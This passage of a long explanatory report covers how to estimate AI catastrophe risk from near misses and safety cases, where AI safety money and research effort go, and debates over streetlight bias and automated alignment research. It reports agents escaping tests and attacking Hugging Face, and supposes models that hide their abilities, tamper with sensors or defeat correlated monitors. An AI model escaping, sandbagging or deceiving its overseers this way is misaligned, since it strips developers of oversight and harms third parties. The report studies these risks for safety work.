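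To use this method, an analyst has to know which steps lie between the near miss and the accident, and how often each safeguard fails once the earlier ones have failed. Engineers can test valves and pumps thousands of times, and they can use physics to calculate how fast a reactor heats up without water. But they can still leave out an important step, such as an operator turning off a working pump.

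Much of this knowledge is missing for AI. A regulator could count how often agents escape from tests. To estimate the chance of a permanent loss of control, it would also need to know what share of escaped agents would seek more power, what they could do with it and what would stop them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and the outside investigators disagreed about what the agents had been trying to do.

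The safeguards may also fail together. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in 100, all three fail one time in a million. But suppose a model clever enough to defeat the first has a 50% chance of defeating each of the others. All three then fail one time in 400, which is 2,500 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar problem in experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for every team. Monitors built from the same model as the agents they watch seem likely to share even more weaknesses.

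A disaster might also follow a sequence of events that nobody has anticipated. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, argues that AI companies' safety frameworks neglect combinations of models and indirect causes that might contribute to a catastrophe through a long and complex chain. An analyst who counts only escapes would miss both. Near misses can already help people estimate the risk of short, familiar sequences, such as an agent reaching the internet and then stealing data, but they are a much weaker basis for estimating the chance of an AI takeover.

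### How safety cases combine the evidence

When no single source of evidence is enough, developers can combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers start with an overall claim, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

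A developer might claim, for example, that a training run will not lead to an attack on another company. It could use tests to show that its strongest models have failed to break out of the training environment, and records of earlier runs to show how often agents try to break out. But neither can rule out that a model would hide its best method until it had a chance to succeed, so the developer would also need a theoretical reason to think this would not happen.

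The weakest assumption usually determines how much the developer can claim. Suppose the risk is one in a million if all the assumptions hold, but there is a 5% chance that the model is hiding something. Littlewood and Strigini suggest cautiously counting the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. The developer could claim only that the risk is no more than about 5%, as with the hospital pump whose engineers doubted their world model. Another ten million clean tasks of the same kind would not change this figure, but research that cut the chance of the model hiding something to 1% would lower it to about 1%.

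Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three safety specialists at the University of York, think in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most safety cases for advanced AI are made too late. Developers argue at release that a model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. In aerospace, by contrast, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. The three want AI safety cases to cover a model's whole life, from before training until its retirement. In their example, the overall claim is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. They consider two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction. For each, they ask for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

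They are right that a developer should remove a danger in training if it can, instead of looking for it at release. But engine designers can rely on a long-tested understanding of metal and heat. AI developers know much less about which training decisions make a model safe, so a complete record of those decisions is weaker evidence of safety. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence in 2011 that recommended practices produce very reliable systems.

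Somebody also has to decide when the remaining risk is low enough. British regulators use the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of one is hard to weigh in the usual way. They think the principle resolves this, but it is not clear that it does, since hardly any precaution costs too much if the harm it prevents has no limit.

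Ryan Greenblatt, whose objection the York paper discusses, argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to defend a conclusion may well stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", where the document becomes a formality. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, but that depends on the company being willing to stop work because of the evidence.

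On 28 September 2026, two months after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that every leading developer produce structured safety documentation before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI asks developers to track how well models recognise tests and block further work when set limits are passed, to store agents' records where nobody can alter them, and to use monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

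The September guidelines answered part of the York criticism by starting with training, but they did not cover a model's use inside the company or by the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also says it now regards training leading models without live internet access as the responsible approach.

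In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the September list far better than current practice, but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Counting these attempts would help with estimates from near misses, because people who count only successful escapes cannot tell whether models rarely try or safeguards usually work.

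Developers could learn more from safety cases by checking later whether their claims held up. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. If AI companies recorded every claim in their safety cases and found that four in 100 failed within a year, readers would know not to accept the next claim as 99.9% certain.

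### What this means for priorities

The value of further experience depends on the kind of failure people want to prevent. The table shows what they could learn from three million tasks.

| Kind of failure | What three million monitored tasks would show | What would add most |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, once in 1,000 tasks | About 3,000 cases | Repairs, followed by another count |
| Visible, once in 10 million tasks | A 26% chance of seeing even one | Near misses and a tested account of their causes |
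| Hidden whenever the model expects monitoring | Probably nothing | Theory, interpretability and experiments designed to expose it |
| Irreversible the first time | Nothing until it is too late | Theory, and limits on what the system can do |

Monitoring and repair work very well for frequent failures, because people can measure the problem, change something and soon see whether the rate has fallen, without needing a complete explanation. For rare or hidden failures, more monitoring of the same kind adds little, and money is better spent on finding out why a model behaves as it does and whether the cause would persist in untested conditions. Even without a mathematical guarantee, this research would help if analysts could use it to identify which safeguards fail together, or to rule out, on good grounds, one way a model might hide its aims.

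Until researchers can do this, developers can make sure that nobody has to rely on an extremely low failure rate. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed to be safer than that had to have separate protection. An AI developer could apply the same rule by keeping an agent out of any job where one failure would be irreversible, unless a simpler system that the agent cannot alter can stop it.

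## Where do the money and the research effort go now?

Philanthropic funders expected to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they gave in 2025. The figures below are one compiler's rough estimates, based on public information as of summer 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical research, security, policy and training |
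| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Projects it recommends to wealthy donors, and its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, and AI's effects on young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Reducing existential risk, including through legal limits on AI |
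| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

Five smaller funders bring the totals to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. The 2026 figures also involve guesswork. Longview's $350 million, for example, is based on the assumption that Longview will direct as much in the second half of the year as in the first.

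Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people). It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone. The compiler's $400 million for 2025 is higher because it counts a different set of grants. The technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

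Coefficient says its main constraint is a shortage of staff. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new member of its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. One grantmaker's opinion about what alignment requires can therefore affect a large part of the field.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could eventually give far more. In a tax filing, OpenAI put the foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Giving away 1% of that each year would come to almost $1.7 billion. But all of it is OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so the foundation's AI safety budget depends on OpenAI's success.

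The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it outside AI safety. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million went to 208 American community organisations. By December 2026, the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months, across all causes, and had paid out several hundred million.

### Public money and company budgets

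Governments give much smaller grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million (about $34 million), including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Its projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI wanted to fund research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more advanced systems. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million.

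The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, for research on how to ensure with high confidence that learning systems are safe. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office instead sought contractors to provide about €9 million of technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models.

Grant lists make governments look more committed to the solution view than they are. The British and American programmes mostly pay outside researchers to make discoveries, whereas the staff who test models or enforce the law are government employees, whose salaries appear in departmental budgets instead. The EU's contracts are an exception because they pay for help with the AI Office's own supervisory work.

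The AI companies' safety budgets are mostly secret and may well exceed all of these grants. In April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. If each engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, three months of their time would cost about $19 million. No list of grants would include that spending, but it is almost as much as Schmidt Sciences expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

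### Sorting the grants

Funders rarely say whether they expect anyone to solve alignment, so their grants are a better guide to their priorities. A grant aims at a *lasting result* if success would leave something people could keep using after the money ran out, such as a theorem, a training method or an explanation of how models work. It aims at a *continuing function* if the benefit would end soon after the work did, as with monitoring, inspections or incident investigation. People who hold the solution view would mostly fund lasting results, and people who hold the management view would mostly fund continuing functions.

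The next table applies this rule to some of the largest grants and programmes announced in 2025 and 2026. It includes the research group FAR.AI, which won funding commitments from several funders, including Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

| Recipient or programme | Amount | Purpose | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, including $52 million with conditions | Rigorous alignment research | Lasting result |
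| OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme | Over $130 million in several grants | Protecting society as AI advances | Mostly continuing function |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Controlling and studying models that may be misaligned | Both |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Public data on the progress of AI | Continuing function |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Independent alignment research | Lasting result |
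| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Research and field-building | Both |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to start | Encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety | Lasting result |

Redwood is a hard case because much of its research is on AI control, which means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. A good control method is a lasting result because Redwood can publish it once and any company can use it, but it protects people only while somebody runs the monitors and responds to their warnings. Redwood also does some continuing work itself, as when Greenblatt helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

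The grant to Epoch AI is easier to classify, because data about AI progress goes out of date within months, but it is less clear which view the grant serves. The data could help people who hope to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives estimate how much time is left, or help people managing it decide when a new ability calls for new tests.

The rule works badly for money spent on training researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reports that MATS, a research mentorship programme, trains more than 100 aspiring AI safety researchers a year, and that graduates of such programmes have worked on interpretability, evaluations and loss of control. One graduate may produce a permanent result by explaining how a network reasons, while another may join a company's monitoring team and do work that has to continue. The funder cannot know in advance which it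 is paying for. Tsimerman's institute is hard to classify for a similar reason, and the coding above assumes that the mathematicians he attracts will mostly want to prove things.

Tools for detecting deception are also hard to classify as either solving or managing alignment. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for interpretability methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer models away from it, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. A successful project would produce a working detector, but somebody would have to run it on every new model, and it might stop working when developers changed their training methods.

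Four of the grants in the table come from Coefficient alone and total about $308 million. Resolution and Tsimerman's institute receive 55%, Redwood 23% and Epoch 22%. By this measure, the largest funder leans towards the solution view, but that depends on Resolution. Without it, only 7% of the remaining $148 million goes towards lasting results, unless one also counts Redwood's work. The grants also cover different periods. Epoch's comes to about $23 million a year and Redwood's to about $35 million, and both organisations will presumably ask for more when the money runs out.

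Coefficient chose to publicise these four examples, and they make up less than a third of what it expected to commit in 2026. It divides its work by timeline and subject rather than by view of alignment. One team plans for the possibility that AI will transform the world within a few years, while the others each take a subject and plan for both earlier and later dates. Coefficient is also running Project Tailwind to find founders for new AI safety organisations, which it describes as institutions that would take responsibility for critical problems nobody currently owns. That description could cover an institute for alignment theory or a permanent board of incident investigators.

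### The grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving and originally called Sequent. Resolution merged with Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory to study how neural networks develop. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it wants to bring rigorous alignment research closer to an even footing with the leading AI companies, which have far more money and work much faster.

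Resolution intends to have AI do part of the theoretical work, because it thinks the best systems can now make real progress on theory. Its computing budget will cover this work and small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs. Resolution will pay salaries well above those at universities and most nonprofits, but it will not match the equity AI companies offer. Coefficient has promised $108 million outright, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Part of the money will go to outside researchers.

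Resolution's work is coded as a lasting result whether or not it finds a solution. Its stated aim is to make progress towards alignment that people can trust with higher confidence, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. A convincing demonstration that some approach can't work would also last, and would save other researchers years of effort. Coefficient had little time to examine the plans. It confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after the first conversation and approved Tsimerman's after 12 days.

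Timaeus began with much less. Manifund, a charity that lets selected individuals decide where to give part of its money, gave it $143,000 in August 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a later grant of $1,557,000. Manifund calculates that if its early grant had been an investment in a company, its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has given through such grants in total. This shows that its grantmakers were good at finding a group that larger funders would later support, but not whether Timaeus's theory helps anyone align an AI. Manifund published the calculation while raising money for its next round.

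Some organisations that do continuing work can also raise money from investors, because companies will pay for their services. Manifund estimates that Apollo Research raised about $20 million in 2026 for its commercial arm. A group that proves theorems about learning has nothing comparable to sell. Lists of philanthropic funding leave out investment, so they may understate how much money goes into evaluation.

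### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

Among these funders, the OpenAI Foundation states the management view most openly. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who heads the programme, calls resilience "a permanent discipline". He compares AI with fire and electricity, which were dangerous until societies developed building codes, testing bodies, circuit breakers and fire services. He recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. The foundation still considers alignment critical, but only as one part of what society needs.

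But his examples support both views. Cities became safer by having both fire services, which a town has to pay for every year, and fire-resistant walls, which need little attention once somebody has invented the material and built them.

Around June 2026, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants in four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. Only model safety is directly about whether AI does what people intend. Zaremba does not say how the money is divided, but an equal split would give model safety about $33 million. The compiler's estimate of $250 million for 2026 covers the whole programme, so only part of it is for alignment.

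Even the money for model safety would be hard to classify as solving or managing alignment. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation said it would support independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. Testing has to continue as models change, while research can produce lasting results. A standard has features of both, because its text lasts but becomes useless unless someone revises it. In September, Paul Christiano, who runs ARC, joined the Foundation's board. ARC's mathematical research is about as far from ongoing management as AI safety work gets, so the programme's emphasis may change.

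Other foundations fund responses to AI but don't appear in lists of AI safety funders. The $500 million Humanity AI coalition made its first grants, worth $18 million, in 2026. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M* reports that the coalition funds social, political and institutional responses to AI and does not support technical alignment research. Someone with a broad view of management might count all of this money as management funding, which would change the balance considerably.

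### Why evaluations are hard to place

In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database by subject. Open Philanthropy had so far recorded $28 million in technical safety grants for the year, and 68% of this, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants were related to a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The remaining $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment and all other subjects.

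While evaluations gained funding, technical grants for other research fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023. The analysis projected $11 million for 2024, which would be a fall of 83% in two years.

The author spent a few hours on this, usually judged a grant by its title, and acknowledges errors. The 68% also refers to a small part of the funder's work. Coefficient now puts its 2024 total for technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million, and $19 million is about 11% of that. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that it had made too few of them, because it had struggled to hire technical grantmakers. He added that when the organisation looked for missed opportunities, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

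The worry in the analysis was that evaluations would show when frightening systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them or causing anyone to respond. The Belfer Center's study of how companies respond to outside evaluations gives some support to the worry that no one would respond.

A grant for a benchmark usually pays someone to build a test, but not to run it on every new model or deal with the results. Managing a risk requires repeated tests, so the 2024 figures do not show that the management view has prevailed. On the solution view, a benchmark is useful for comparing methods but does not explain why any of them works.

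The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a benchmark that can serve work on both solving and managing alignment. In January 2024, Manifund gave $190,000 to a project that paid consultants to write its questions, about 3,600 in all, on dangerous knowledge such as how to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. The benchmark became the standard one for research on making a model forget what it has learned. Researchers seeking a permanent way to remove dangerous knowledge can use the questions to check a new method, and companies can use them to test each model before release. The benchmark will stay useful only as long as the questions stay out of training data.

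How Open Philanthropy's 2024 technical grants divide between solving alignment and managing it therefore depends on how benchmarks are classified. The grants aimed overwhelmingly at lasting results if a finished benchmark counts as one, but about two-thirds of the money went to management if a benchmark counts as part of a continuing function. A more informative classification would separate funding for building a test, for running it again, and for making sure someone acts on the findings. The 2024 grants probably paid mainly for building tests.

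### What researchers publish

Published papers also indicate where effort goes. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from an open research database, and added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

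A keyword search then picked out roughly half of the papers as possible safety research, and an AI model rejected about two-thirds of those. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. For most counts, the researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

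They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of which takes place before release. The companies published little about policy or the effects of products already in use, and almost nothing about the safety of AI agents. Research on bias and ethics came mainly from universities. Company papers received an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, so company priorities have a disproportionate influence on other researchers.

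In a separate keyword search, Strauss and colleagues looked for papers on high-stakes issues in the use of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false answers. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors, they counted 67 such papers among 1,527 from companies (4%) and 217 among 3,578 from universities (6%).

These are percentages of all papers on generative AI, so they do not mean that only 4% of companies' safety research dealt with high-stakes uses. Many of the papers the search found were not safety research. Only 18% of those mentioning finance were, and 26% of those on medicine. If these proportions were the same for companies and universities, about one in eight company safety papers and one in five university ones dealt with high-stakes uses. That still leaves a gap between companies and universities, but the subject looks less neglected.

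Company attention also varied widely by subject. The companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which includes false answers and coding errors, and the universities published 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. The companies published eight papers on misinformation and the universities 53. Only 22 papers from either group covered behaviour such as persuasion or flattery, and none of these examined addiction to AI or the relationships people form with it.

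The method has several weaknesses. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper that mentioned only patients. A model gave each safety paper a single category, and the researchers had labelled the alignment category "pre-deployment" from the start. Some studies of flattery were put in that category, even though flattery mainly matters once people are using the product. Some of the concentration of research before release therefore comes from how the researchers defined their categories. The paper is also inconsistent about which OpenAI model did the sorting.

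The sample leaves out some of the organisations that work most on testing and incidents, including METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. It also excludes the system cards that companies publish with new models, where they report many of their safety tests.

A larger problem is that companies don't publish everything they do. Strauss and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind has held back research for competitive reasons, and in their own data its output falls steeply between 2023 and 2024. Only the companies can see detailed records of how people use their models, and they may not want to publish evidence of harm that could be used in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues, who belong to a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, want outside researchers to have protected access to those records.

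A theory group's main output is papers, while a company could run an excellent monitoring team for years without publishing anything. OpenAI, for example, didn't have to describe the monitor for its long-running model. Counting papers therefore tends to overstate how much of the field's work aims at lasting results. But even if companies are doing good work in private, the gap in public knowledge is real, because other developers and regulators can't learn from research they never see.

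The count also stops in March 2025, before most of the incidents with AI agents that have since changed company practice. The Belfer Center's collection of outside evaluations is more recent, and it confirms that a lot of testing happens outside the eleven institutions in the earlier study. But it contains only evaluations, so it can't show whether researchers are paying more attention to AI in use.

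## Does the field prefer work that is easy to measure?

Counts of grants and papers show where effort goes, but not whether it goes to the most important problems. Many people who hope to solve alignment think it doesn't. They accuse the field of streetlight bias, the tendency to study what is easy to measure instead of what matters most. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

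### How researchers could drift towards easy problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a well-known version of this accusation in December 2024. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he claims that most AI safety researchers choose problems because they are easy, not because humanity's survival might depend on them.

He explains this with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check its answer. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob has produced something,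 but very hard to measure whether he has made human survival more likely.

This can have a large effect when repeated across a field. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 20% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one produce a result, and funders renew grants only for those who do. After two years, two people are still working on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one. The outcome would be the same even if the hard problem mattered a hundred times more, because renewal doesn't depend on a problem's importance.

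Wentworth thinks AI companies choose among theories in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy. One expert tells him that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another has a theory that might, with some effort, justify racing in certain circumstances. The executive adopts the second theory, which lets him keep racing, and his company gradually makes it even more convenient.

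Wentworth thinks newcomers also turn away from the hardest questions on their own, so selection doesn't explain everything. His example is Carol, who realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People would then see nothing wrong, so they couldn't learn from the failure or train the model to avoid it. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, but she has no idea where to begin, and within seconds she is thinking about something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that her work will help align near-term AI, which can then solve the rest. Jan Leike's plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher follows the same reasoning, though that doesn't make it wrong.

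For many of the problems people call neglected, it is hard to tell whether an attempted solution has worked. These problems include sensor tampering and supervising AI whose work is too difficult for people to judge. Some failures may appear only in models more capable than today's, or only after an agent has worked for days. Other critics think the field neglects basic scientific questions about what intelligence is and how minds come to have goals.

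### What Wentworth's critics replied

Wentworth explains how streetlight bias could arise, but he assumes that the field has this bias rather than trying to prove it. He refers doubters to earlier essays and acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. This can be true. An easy problem is the better choice if a hard one is ten times as valuable but a researcher is 50 times less likely to make progress on it. The reviewer also disliked "armchair psychologizing" about why other researchers disagree, and accused Wentworth of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS trainees. The trainees' background matters to Wentworth's proposed remedy, because he blames recruitment through student clubs and wants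 people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, working in a community mostly separate from the existing field.

Leo Gao, the OpenAI interpretability researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. AI research advanced alarmingly fast even though most of its papers contributed nothing to the progress. Wentworth agreed that most research is poor, but said that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao answered that this had been true of AI too, where many academics ignored or disliked the early papers on making language models larger. A field can therefore overlook its most important work for years and still succeed, though this is less reassuring if alignment has to succeed by a deadline.

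Another reviewer found the essay insightful but questioned its premise that researchers should confront one big problem directly. People with good judgement can also make important discoveries by following their curiosity.

Coefficient's 2026 decision to fund Resolution shows that funders can support hard problems. But we can't tell from one funder's decision how many people like Alice had already left.

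### When alignment research improves the product

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, gave some historical background for Wentworth's claim about companies. He argued in *What just happened?* (August 2026) that alignment researchers had played a major role in making AI more capable, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning. The alignment community had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Ngo calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

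Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed a way to supervise AI whose work people could not judge unaided, and they justified RLHF as a first step toward such methods. RLHF made language models much more useful. People preferred the answers of an OpenAI model trained with it to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. Some alignment researchers also joined WebGPT, a project to let models browse the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT used techniques from both projects. According to Ngo, the principled supervision methods that RLHF was supposed to lead to mostly never arrived.

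Ngo thinks researchers found it too easy to justify such work. Some argued, for example, that faster progress now would use up the easy improvements and so prevent a more dangerous jump later. This reasoning could excuse speeding up almost anything. He wants researchers to aim for deep scientific understanding, state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and admit when those beliefs prove false.

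Christiano has defended his work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo that researchers have to study simple methods first, because otherwise they can't tell whether a complicated one adds anything. If debate seemed to work, for instance, the benefit might come entirely from the human feedback it uses. He also thinks practical applications help expose illusory progress, and that people who rely on their own sense of what is profound are liable to follow intellectual fads.

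Marks considers it basically inevitable that alignment progress will help companies sell AI, since many of the most visible faults in their products are alignment faults. He accepts that the argument for speeding up now to avoid a jump later looks bad in retrospect, but he wants a more careful account of the benefits. Today's models mostly don't cause havoc, and people can read much of their reasoning, neither of which was guaranteed.

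Ngo attributes most of this to luck. He admits that he cannot reliably work out what would have happened without the alignment researchers, and does not claim to be confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. His case therefore depends on showing that researchers were rationalising, which is hard to establish from outside. One commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and a critic of AI companies, had praised an early OpenAI paper that applied RLHF to summarising text, because it measured how far the method could be pushed before it broke down. Ngo said this moved him slightly towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet at the time.

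Another commenter argued, without guessing at anyone's motives, that AI companies will eventually work on problems their executives and customers can see. Safety researchers who solve such problems early may only bring that work forward, whereas problems that are hard even to explain will get attention only if somebody deliberately chooses them. The best reply was that a company might see a problem clearly enough to work on it, but not clearly enough to stop building more powerful models until it had a solution, so early work on visible problems could still make a difference. Even so, the argument gives charitable funders a good reason to favour the problems that are hard to explain, because companies have far more money than they do to spend on the visible ones.

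### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (2024) tested part of the complaint by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with both capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as an advance in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

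For example, suppose a benchmark tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a company's new model scores 80% where the old one scored 60%. If other models with the same general knowledge as the new one average 78%, that knowledge could explain all but two of the 20 points. The improvement is real and users benefit from it, but most of it would have happened anyway, so the benchmark is a poor guide for deciding which safety research to fund.

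"Safetywashing" proposes to define AI safety research by goals that people can separate empirically from general progress in capabilities. This would help funders avoid paying for what companies already do, but it could also exclude useful work. If Marks is right that solving deep alignment problems will also make products better, the best safety research may not look separate from capabilities work. A benchmark that correlates weakly with general capabilities might also measure something trivial.

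The results also describe models from 2024 or earlier, before agents did much of the work they do now. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports an impression that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs illustrate intuitions, not data. The pattern may well be real, but it could mean either that alignment is improving or that the measures partly capture capability.

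### Automated researchers need a score

Automation could strengthen any preference for measurable problems. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to correct ten faults in smaller models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. The human researchers chose such faults partly because many already had public benchmarks, and contrasted them with supervising superhuman AI and eliciting latent knowledge, which are hard to score.

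For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one. A model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, rather than the ordinary average of 50%.

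For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the fault in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests. Using several benchmarks was important, because methods developed against only one did not generalise.

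The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

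The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training. That would buy less than a day of one human researcher's time at the $150 an hour the study paid.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that where a fault has no benchmark, the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". Other automated projects have also started from measurable problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent in March that worked on flattery, political bias and one kind of safeguard bypass. Anthropic also reports that agents outperformed human researchers at the task of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This task is closer to supervising superhuman AI, but researchers can score it only because they already know the right answers.

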